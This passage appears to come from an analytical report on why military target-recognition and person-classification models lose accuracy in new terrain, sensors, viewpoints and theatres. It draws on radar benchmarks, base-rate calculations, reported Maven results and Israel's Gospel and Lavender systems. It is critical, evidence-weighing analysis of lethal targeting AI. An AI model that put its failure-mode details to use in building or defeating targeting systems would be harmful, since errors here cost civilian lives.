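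Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much each part of an MSTAR image contributes to the network's decision. They divided the images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. They then used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it can see only certain regions, with faint noise in place of the rest. With c for clutter, t for the vehicle (the target) and s for its shadow, the contribution of clutter is

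φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Each bracket is the change in the score when clutter is added to the regions already shown to the network. The weights average these changes over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. A ConvNeXt with 28 million parameters had the largest share for clutter and the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, but the vehicle contributed only 27% of that network's decision.

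Li and colleagues also looked for the features of the grass that reveal a vehicle's type. One cue is the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which differs between types but is almost the same for each type in the training and test images. This ratio depends partly on the height and moisture of the vegetation, which affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. When Li and colleagues adjusted the images so that the ratio no longer depended on vehicle type, the networks relied less on the background clutter. The larger networks still used it heavily, apparently because they had memorised its texture.

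Shaya traces warnings about this problem back to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, yet Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR. They designed their own data set to be more realistic, with five scenes instead of one. But Shaya found that when the same scenes appear in training and test, a network given only the background still identifies the right one of 40 vehicles 63.3% of the time.

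This cue helped in the training scenes but evidently reduced accuracy in new ones. The network scored 22.8% in the factory, city and woodland scenes with the background visible, and 30.8% when Shaya trained and tested it with the background blacked out. Even with the background blacked out, accuracy fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones, so the shortcut accounts for only a small part of the loss. This estimate is approximate because some ground remained visible around the vehicles.

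Data on a real adversary could easily contain similar shortcuts. If most of a force's pictures of a missile launcher come from one base, and most of its pictures of trucks come from roads, a model can tell the two apart by the background. It would then miss a launcher on a road, where the force would most want to find it.

### New ground, angles and sensors

Changing the scene also alters the image of the vehicle itself. In the factory scenes of ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues found that buildings and roadside trees could cast radar shadows over a vehicle and weaken its echo. In woodland, echoes from tall trees overlapped with the vehicle's. Cropping the image does not remove either effect.

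Liu and colleagues changed one condition at a time and tested ten networks. The results below are for ConvNeXt, one of the best of them under familiar conditions:

| What changed between training and test | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 88.4% |
| Polarisation (the direction in which the radio waves vibrate) | 24,361 | 83.1% |
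| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 18,636 | 21.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% |

The first row makes the later drops look somewhat larger than they are, because it has far more training images and near-duplicates make a random split easier. The tests of polarisation and depression angle are a fairer comparison because they used the same number of training images, and the drop was 40 points larger for the change of angle than for the change of polarisation. On this evidence, a force that changes its radar has less reason to worry than one that flies the same radar at a different height or over a different landscape.

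HDANet did best of the ten networks in new scenes, reaching 33.6%. It had an extra training task that taught it to separate the vehicle from the ground. Liu and colleagues concluded that they had not found a good way to handle changes of scene or angle.

Shaya looked more closely at depression angle, holding the training set at only 230 images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. A larger training set might do better, but the results suggest why data from one war may not suit another even if the vehicles are identical. An air force that could fly directly over its last opponent may have to stay far outside the next one's air defences and watch from a much shallower angle.

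For cameras, the change of viewpoint can be even greater. Many detectors learn from ground-level photographs, which show the wheels of cars and the fronts of buildings. Neither is visible from directly overhead. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words, and found that rewording the request, for example by adding "aerial view of", did not close the gap between ground-level and aerial performance. The best F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.53 on an aerial data set of clear, well-separated objects and 0.12 on one with densely packed objects. A good score on one kind of aerial image is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

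Researchers have studied the effect of geography most thoroughly with satellite images of buildings and farmland. FMoW-WILDS, an early benchmark from 2021, contains images in 62 categories of building and land use. *OT on the Map* (2026) describes it as a test of how models handle changes in both place and time. A military model trained on last decade's images of an adversary's bases must likewise handle whatever the adversary has built since.

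Newer and larger models still have this problem. Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, tested three models that were first trained on large collections of satellite images and are supposed to work in many regions. When trained to map crops in some US states and tested in others, all three did much worse in the unfamiliar states, predicting only the most common crops and missing the rare ones. A military model that failed in the same way would label every vehicle as the adversary's most common truck and miss the few launchers.

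Researchers have run similar tests on vehicles, including one funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on aerial pictures of cars in Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on pictures from Utah. They scaled all the pictures to 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so cars appeared the same size in both places. The detectors scored between 53% and 63% on average precision, another measure that combines misses and false alarms.

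Fang and colleagues then trained the same detectors on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images, and tested them in Utah again, where they scored from 50% to 71%. YOLOv8 did better when trained on DOTA than on the New Zealand images, while YOLOv5 did worse, so neither source was best for every detector. The scores don't measure how much accuracy the detectors lost by being trained elsewhere, because even a detector trained on Utah images might score poorly there.

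Aerial benchmarks also make it hard to tell which change causes a detector to fail. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that DOTA's images are concentrated in certain places and periods, so several conditions change together. If a detector fails on a picture of a snowy village, the cause could be the snow, the village or the camera. Infrared video has the same problem. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), drone data sets differ in location, time of day, height, weather and sensor all at once.

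Weather is easier to isolate, because engineers can add it to existing pictures. Diet and colleagues did this with road-traffic images and found that heavy rain could push classification accuracy below 80%. Heavy rain impaired a network's ability to name an object more than its ability to locate it, while heavy fog did the opposite. But simulated weather may be a poor substitute for real weather. Diet and colleagues cite work by Taori and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between how well models withstand artificial changes and how well they withstand natural ones.

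### When military vehicles are rarer

The earlier example of prior-probability shift showed that a detector's alerts become less reliable where its targets are rarer. To calculate the effect, let π be the base rate (the share of all observed vehicles that are military), S the detector's sensitivity (the share of military vehicles that it flags) and F its false-alarm rate (the share of civilian vehicles that it flags). By Bayes' rule, the share of alerts that are correct is

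Sπ / [Sπ + F(1 − π)]

In an invented example, a detector flags 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. Among 10,000 vehicles near a front line, 1,000 might be military. The detector flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 civilian vehicles, so 91% of its alerts are correct. In a region where 0.5% of vehicles are military, only 50 of 10,000 are. The detector flags 45 of these and about 100 civilian vehicles, so only 31% of its alerts are correct.

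In the odds form of the rule, the odds that an alert is correct equal the odds before the alert, π/(1 − π), multiplied by S/F, which is 90 for this detector. At the front line, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1. In the second region, odds of 1 to 199 rise only to about 0.45 to 1. To get back to 10 to 1 at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, which is 22 times lower than its current rate, and few detectors can be improved that much.

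Base rates differ this much in real data. Fang and colleagues divided their aerial images into squares 14 metres across and counted how many contained a small vehicle. From their figures, the share is about 6.3% in the DOTA training images and 0.56% in the Utah test images. For a detector with the sensitivity and false-alarm rate above, 86% of alerts would be correct on the first set and 34% on the second.

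Benchmarks probably have high base rates of targets, because the people who compile them look for pictures with something in them, whereas a surveillance drone mostly films empty fields. A force that judges a detector by its share of correct alerts on a benchmark is therefore likely to see a lower share in use, even at home. A difference in base rates can also help, since a detector that produced too many false alarms in a city may be usable at the front.

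Base rates also affect which label a classifier chooses. If 80% of the armoured vehicles in the training data are T-72s, "T-72" is a sensible guess for a blurred shape, and training rewards the network for making it. Against an adversary with few T-72s, that guess will often be wrong. This may partly explain why the models that Shang and colleagues tested defaulted to predicting common crops in unfamiliar states.

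A real move to another theatre would change more than the base rate. Suppose that unfamiliar vehicles and terrain also cut the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 60% and raise its false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, which would be a mild decline compared with those in the radar experiments. If 0.5% of the vehicles were military, only 9% of the alerts would then be correct. An analyst would have to check about eleven alerts to find one military vehicle, and the detector would miss two in five military vehicles entirely.

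## What has been reported from military tests and operations?

Armed forces rarely publish how well their recognition models work in the field, so the public has to rely on remarks by officers, accounts from users and reporting by a few journalists. These sources describe several models that did badly in new conditions. But when the adversary was new, the terrain, weather or sensors usually were too, and some of the best-known cases involved no new adversary.

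### The Air Force model that was "confidently wrong"

The most often quoted figures on this subject come from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his December 2021 account of a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that on this data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

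Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change reduced accuracy the most. The angle alone might have caused the failure, since a steeper view cut the accuracy of Shaya's radar network to a similar level. Simpson did not mention any change of adversary, so his example shows a model failing with a new sensor and viewpoint, which could happen to a force still watching the same enemy.

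Later articles report these details less accurately. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the missile surface-to-air, perhaps because Defense One's article later mentions Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles as hard to photograph. In the Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". That suggests a field trial, but Simpson was describing an experiment and did not say it took place in the field. He also did not give the score under the original conditions or the number of images, so nobody outside the Air Force can work out how far accuracy fell or how much chance contributed.

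### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven developed its first model for the Middle East and sent it there in December 2017 to identify people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, the model was about 80% accurate, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, gives the clearest public account of how the models performed elsewhere. She told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that people there walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

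Bloomberg had already published some accuracy figures in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. The main public figures are these:

| Place or conditions | Reported success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | about 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
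| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Adverse conditions, published in 2024 | below 30% | Air Force Times |

The rows probably describe different models, and they may not measure the same thing. Manson gives "accuracy" for the Philippines and "detection scores" for Ukraine. If both mean the share of objects the software found, the share it missed rose from three in ten in Afghanistan to seven in ten in the Philippines. None of the figures comes with a false-alarm rate. The last row may also overlap with the Ukrainian one, because some accounts of the 2024 report attribute the drop to snow, whereas Air Force Times mentions bad weather and poor visibility.

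It is also unclear what the comparison with analysts measured. Some accounts say that soldiers and software had to identify tanks, while others mention only objects. Manson says the Maven team had struggled to test its models partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also considered a direct comparison unfair, since software could search far more territory than any person and pass what it found to someone for checking. A model that searches a whole province and is right 60% of the time may find more tanks in a day than an analyst who is right 84% of the time on the pictures in front of him.

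These 2024 figures are out of date, because engineers have since retrained Maven's models and the software around them has changed a great deal. But Air Force Times was still quoting them in the present tense in March 2026, and neither the Pentagon nor the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appears to have published newer ones.

Poor scores in snow or jungle do not by themselves prove that the training data was at fault, because snow and foliage also hide things from people, and no public source gives the analysts' score in the same conditions. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them when they got fed up. Bad labels would lower a model's accuracy everywhere, including in the desert.

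### Russian tanks in 2022

The closest recorded case to a failure against a new adversary comes from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and used Maven to look for Russian forces. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks".

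Maven's models could not recognise tanks or tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they were of no use for assessing battle damage. They also had trouble with objects in snow. The trouble with tanks came from a change of adversary, since Maven had learned mainly from footage of irregular forces with few armoured vehicles. Snow was a condition of the theatre and would have caused problems with any enemy. The difficulty with missing turrets could arise in any war that involves tanks.

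The Americans then gathered more satellite pictures, including images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services retrain the models. Detection scores started to rise again. This is the best evidence that the old training data caused much of the failure, because the new images evidently contained enough information for a model to find the tanks. However, Manson gives no final score, and the new training images showed the same force the models were looking for. She also points out that a military might not have time to retrain its models in the opening days of a war.

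### Chinese ships and the limits of more data

In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and train models to detect them. By the summer of 2025 the team could show General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", even though the team had an enormous amount of data on the right adversary.

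Certain naval drones carry only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones that the United States is developing. She blames late software deliveries, infighting between offices and companies that preferred their own models to Maven's, as well as the difficulty of fitting one model to many kinds of drone. Because target recognition can fail for reasons other than biased training data, a report that it "failed" on a drone is weak evidence of data bias unless the report explains what went wrong.

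Planners may accept a weaker model at sea. Manson has heard the argument that once a war has started and civilian ships have had time to leave an area, nearly every ship still there will be hostile. A model would then only need to detect a ship. The base rate of hostile ships would be close to one, so few alerts would be false alarms. This holds only if civilian ships have left and the force knows where its own vessels are.

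### What Ukrainian users report

Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In March 2026 he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged, according to Air Force Times. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. His company has a human operator make the final decision to strike.

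Matviyuk's complaint was about the same Russian army that Ukrainian developers have filmed for years, so it does not concern a model that learned the wrong adversary. Camouflage can defeat a model by making a familiar tank look unfamiliar, and training on pictures of disguised tanks might help to correct that. It can also hide a tank so completely that the picture doesn't contain enough information to identify it, in which case more training images would not help.

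Matviyuk's figure of "less than half" seems lower than the 70% that Ukraine's defence ministry claims for its own detector, but the two may not conflict. The ministry's detector searches video from many drones, while Matviyuk was speaking as a maker of strike drones. Both figures also depend on how each source counts targets that nobody saw. A crew can't know how many hidden vehicles it flew past, so Matviyuk's figure is presumably an estimate.

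Soldiers who have tried AI guidance disagree about it. Euromaidan Press, citing a Forbes article, reported that a National Guard drone commander who goes by "Michael" called his unit's tests "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background. Michael also disputed developers' claims of an 80% hit rate. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and coped badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground.

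In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by "Mex" described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said the strike would have been impossible without the extra guidance.

Most of these remarks concern the last part of a drone's flight. Breaking Defense reports that AI typically guides the drone over the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which helps when jamming cuts the pilot's control signal. CSIS says such software can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. During this approach, the software may recognise a tank correctly and then lose it when it turns behind a hedge. A hit rate therefore depends on tracking, steering and warhead reliability as well as recognition.

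Experience with AI-guided drones was also limited when some of these soldiers spoke. Breaking Defense reported that of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. The early trials may be weak evidence about newer models, and none of these users was comparing adversaries.

### Why Minab is a different kind of failure

Many people blamed AI for the strike on the elementary school in Minab. The AI Incident Database lists it as a "purportedly AI-enabled" case (*Incident 1492*). The latest published toll is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

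Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that, according to former military officials, people, not software, had put the site on the target list. It was a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, and probably came from lists that the United States had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials thought an AI error was unlikely.

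No public account of the strike describes a recognition model mistaking the school for a military building because it had been trained on a different adversary. The database entry concerned the right adversary and the right place, and it had once been accurate, since the building used to be inside the Revolutionary Guard's compound. Training a model on thousands of Iranian schools would not have changed the entry. A model that compared old and new satellite pictures might have detected the added walls and the separate entrance. Albergotti reports that reviewers who spotted an anomaly would normally have asked for such a check, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

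Still, blaming humans and not AI is too simple. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

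Staff also had little time to catch the mistake. Maven cut their work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site, the Los Angeles Times reports. Investigators do not know whether such a review would have caught the error. On this evidence, the AI-related fault was excessive trust in software that processed a wrong entry quickly. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

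Old target records and skewed training sets can both arise because armed forces keep better information on places where they are already fighting. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria, until then a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried in June. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical target information took more than a year. A force entering a neglected theatre could therefore have a model trained on few of the local vehicles and a database that still lists buildings by their former use, and would have to correct each separately.

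### How reliable is the record?

Nearly all the detailed figures on Maven come from Bloomberg, which published the 2024 numbers and employs Manson, whose book is the source for the review and the subject of both interviews. A reviewer for Lawfare found it hard to understand how she had obtained so much information. Her access is a credit to her reporting, but it also means that few outsiders can check it. The Air Force case depends on one general's remarks. No armed force has released the images, labels and error counts from any of these tests, so the agreement between several articles adds little evidence beyond the original accounts.

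Governments have good reasons to conceal failures. An enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would know when to move. Failures can also be embarrassing. Advisers to the US defence secretary planned to withhold the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If that report showed that a model had classified the building, the case would need to be reassessed. A company that hopes to sell a model to other armies also has no incentive to publicise the model's bad results.

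Some people also gain from making failures sound worse. An officer who blames the training data strengthens the case for buying more of it. Maven's veterans can make themselves look good by saying that the models failed and the team fixed them. Drone pilots may be reluctant to praise software that could replace part of their skill, and campaigners against autonomous weapons benefit from the most alarming numbers. Journalists are more likely to write about a fall from 70% to 30% than about a model that worked much as before in a new country.

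Judging by the public cases, recognition models have probably suffered large drops in performance outside the laboratory, but these cases don't establish how often models fail abroad. Ukraine in 2022 provides the strongest evidence that a new adversary caused part of such a drop. Measuring that part would require testing the same model on two armies' vehicles with the same sensor, in similar terrain and weather.

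## Does the same failure occur when models classify people and behaviour?

Models that classify people probably fail in new places for the same reasons as models that classify vehicles, and they also have weaknesses of their own. No public test has measured how often they fail. A model can learn the shape of a tank, but nothing visible marks a member of an armed group that wears no uniform, so the model has to use behavioural proxies. These are observable habits, such as phone use or social contacts, that correlated with membership in its training data.

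Labels for people are also less certain than labels for equipment. An engineer who doubts that a picture shows a T-72 can check it against other pictures of the tank. The label "member of an armed group" is an analyst's judgement, based on intercepted calls, informants and other partial evidence. If the analysts count a group's accountants or ambulance crews as members, the model learns to flag similar people. A high test score then shows only that the model agrees with the analysts, because the test labels are also their judgements.

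### How a proxy loses its meaning

How much a proxy reveals depends on how common it is among both fighters and civilians. Like a detector's alert, it multiplies the odds, in this case the odds that a person is a fighter. The multiplier is the share of fighters who show the proxy divided by the share of civilians who do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of fighters and 5% of civilians in one country use prepaid phone cards. Using a prepaid card then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 12. In a second country, 60% of fighters and 50% of civilians use them, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.2. A model fitted to the first country still multiplies by 12 and overstates the odds tenfold.

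The fighters behave identically in both countries, so a force could know its new enemy very well and still make this mistake if it didn't also know how the civilians live. Errors can compound, because prepaid cards, frequent changes of address and calls abroad may all result from the same thing, such as migrant work. If a simple model treated three such signs as independent and overstated the weight of each tenfold, it would overstate the odds that someone is a fighter a thousandfold.

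### Civilians taken for threats

According to SIPRI, a biased model can lead to civilian harm by mistaking civilians for threats or by failing to detect them. SIPRI's examples are plausible scenarios rather than records of actual strikes. They draw on expert interviews, published work and a 2025 workshop in Stockholm, where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons and decision-support systems.

Prepaid phone cards are one example of the first path. Bruun and Bo, who summarised the SIPRI report for the Red Cross, point out that migrant workers may use them heavily. Another example is a group of young men carrying weapons. In footage from one war, nearly every such group might be a fighting unit. In a society where men take rifles to hunts or fire them at celebrations, the same model could classify wedding guests as fighters. Conversely, a model trained on data from a place with many armed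 wedding parties might treat rifles as weak evidence and miss a real unit elsewhere.

Buildings present a similar problem when only their use makes them military. A temporary command centre has no defining architecture, so a model has to identify it partly by who comes and goes. SIPRI warns that a model trained without suitable local examples may classify religious gatherings as enemy activity. Some of the workshop's experts thought the risk of bias grows as a decision relies more on such "soft metrics".

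Workshop participants also considered a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while searching for a target) that would hold its fire if it detected a person with arms raised above their head. Several objected that gestures of surrender depend on context and culture. Surrenders are also rare, so even a large set of combat footage may contain few.

### Civilians not detected

On the second path, a model that estimates how many civilians are near a target misses some of them. In SIPRI's example, a model trained without images of people in wheelchairs has in effect learned to use an upright, walking figure as its proxy for a person. That proxy becomes less accurate as a war goes on, because the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in conflict, according to evidence cited by SIPRI.

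Objects can go undetected in the same way. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a decision-support system that has learned to recognise protected buildings from Western architecture, such as churches. It might fail to recognise a place of worship in another style and so leave it off the list of things to avoid.

SIPRI also mentions phone activity as a proxy for civilian presence. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a real example, an Israeli tool that tracked more than a million mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Journalists saw a map of 620 blocks, each coloured by how much of its population had left. Officers told the journalists that the information helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use.

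Such a tool has to estimate the number of people from the number of active phones. If n phones are active in a block and a share r of residents normally has an active phone, the estimated population is n/r. In an invented example, 100 active phones and an r of 50% give an estimate of 200 people. If a power cut reduces r to 10%, 100 active phones correspond to 1,000 people, and a tool that still uses 50% misses 800 of them. Israel cut Gaza's external power lines early in the war, and the fighting badly damaged its phone network, so r almost certainly fell.

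The military used phones as a stand-in for civilians in conditions that made them a poor one. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where it used the tool, or what other information supplemented it, so this does not show that a particular strike went ahead on a false count. Both errors can affect the same household, as when a prepaid card makes a migrant worker look suspicious and his family is missing from the count because they have no phones.

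### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly learned

Israel's Gospel and Lavender are the best-known systems reported to help select targets from patterns in intelligence. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. It combines hundreds of predictive algorithms and searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, according to the NZ Herald. Its image recognition could find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures of Gaza that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel.

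Human Rights Watch describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and says officers choose the score above which someone can become a target. Much of this description comes from a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, discussed a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

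A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, suggests that such a tool might use proxies like social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address. Repeated changes of phone or address could have been informative in a quiet year. But during a war that drives most of a population from its homes, civilians make these changes constantly, so the proxy can lose its value even though the adversary and the place are the same.

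The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the people labelled as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. It also reported that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000, with an accuracy of about 90%. Fortune (2024) relayed these claims but could not verify them. If 90% was the share of marked people who belonged to an armed group, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not. But if the analysts who checked the results used the same loose definition of an operative as the training data, the true number of people wrongly marked would be higher.

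Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about the definition behind the training labels. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If the labels followed a similarly broad definition, the model would have learned to identify the wider group of people it covers. No public evidence shows which definition the military used.

### Learning without examples of what is not a target

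The presentation described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers have a list of people whom analysts consider militants, and a much larger population about whom the analysts have reached no conclusion. The model looks for characteristics that distinguish the first group and then searches for them in the second. Let x be the data on a person, y = 1 mean that the person is a militant, and s = 1 mean that analysts have labelled the person as one. If the analysts never label a civilian by mistake, then

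P(s=1 | x) = P(s=1 | y=1, x) × P(y=1 | x)

A model trained to predict the labels estimates the left-hand side, but the force wants to know the last term. The two are proportional only if analysts are equally likely to have found a militant whatever x is. Suppose that 2% of people are militants in each of two districts, and that analysts have found half of them in one district and a tenth in the other. The labelled shares are 1% and 0.2%, so the model would rate residents of the closely watched district as five times as suspicious, although the real risk is the same. With a new adversary, the labels would likewise reflect where the intelligence service had its sources.

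The claim that Gospel had no examples of rejected targets comes from an assessment of the May 2021 war in Gaza by JINSA (2021), a Washington institute that promotes American military cooperation with Israel. The assessment describes algorithms that learned the patterns of likely Hamas targets, such as rocket launchers. It says the military lacked data on "what is not a target" because records of intelligence that analysts had examined and dismissed "were not preserved".

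The passage refers to "this system" without naming Gospel. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it first used Gospel operationally in Gaza in 2021, so JINSA probably meant Gospel or something closely connected with it. The assessment otherwise praises the campaign highly, so JINSA is unlikely to have invented the flaw. However, the assessment describes the situation in 2021, and the military may have started keeping such records since.

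Rejected targets are valuable training examples because they are the hardest cases. A city of 10,000 buildings might contain 100 rocket workshops and 200 ordinary metalworking shops with similar deliveries and power use. Engineers without records of rejections might use randomly chosen buildings as examples of non-targets. Most would be houses, which are easy to tell from workshops, and a few might be undiscovered rocket workshops, which would train the model to classify rocket workshops as non-targets.

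Such a model might flag 90 of the rocket workshops, 160 of the metalworking shops and 20 other buildings (invented figures). Two-thirds of its 270 suggestions would be wrong, even though it would wrongly flag only 1.8% of all the non-targets. A file of metalworking shops that analysts had examined and dismissed would provide training examples of the buildings the model wrongly flags. Without one, the engineers also could not measure the false-alarm rate on such buildings.

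JINSA also describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms became better at finding targets like those already identified. This works well as long as analysts catch the errors. If they accept a metalworking shop as a rocket workshop and add it to the training data, the model labels the next such shop a rocket workshop with higher confidence.

Examples for a negative class do seem to exist. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic, as saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets a machine has proposed. Whether anyone stores those decisions and trains models on them is not public. Even if they do, the examples would describe buildings in Gaza, and a metalworking shop in southern Lebanon or Tehran may look different from one in Gaza.

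### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF calls it "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that it uses them in ways inconsistent with international law. It says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it is never enough to make them a target.

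In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with its own officer's presentation, unless the tool in the presentation was not Lavender or the IDF had stopped using it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

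Much of the military's reply concerns who makes the decision, not whether the suggestions are skewed. A hurried analyst might approve a poor model's suggestions that a careful one could reject. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military also told the Washington Post that such tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. The military has published no error rates or description of the training data that would allow anyone to check these claims.

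### Has Israel moved these systems to another adversary?

No public evidence shows that Israel has used a model fitted to Hamas in Gaza unchanged on another adversary. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) describes an AI system that has helped Israel find and kill Hezbollah members in Lebanon. The system combines data from phones, traffic cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones and social media. These are broadly the same kinds of source as in Gaza, but Israel has watched Hezbollah for decades and could have trained a model on Lebanese data from the start.

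One of the dead was Ahmad Turmus, 62, who acted as a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of a border village. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved into an administrative role and was helping repair workers and civil defence crews to get the village running. Israel said he was rebuilding Hezbollah's infrastructure. The two sides agree on who he was and whom he worked for, but disagree about how to classify his work, and the labels contain the same kind of judgement. If a model treated contact with him as suspicious, it would also give higher scores to the repair crews he telephoned.

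For Iran there are only allegations. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes the journalist Jacob Ward, who says that the systems from Gaza are now "running over Iran". It also quotes Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, who says that Israel bombed a Tehran park called "Police Park" because AI had apparently mistaken it for a police site. Parsi inferred this from the park's name and offered no evidence about the software. Even if he is right, a program that searched maps for the word "police" would make the same mistake with no training on data from Gaza.

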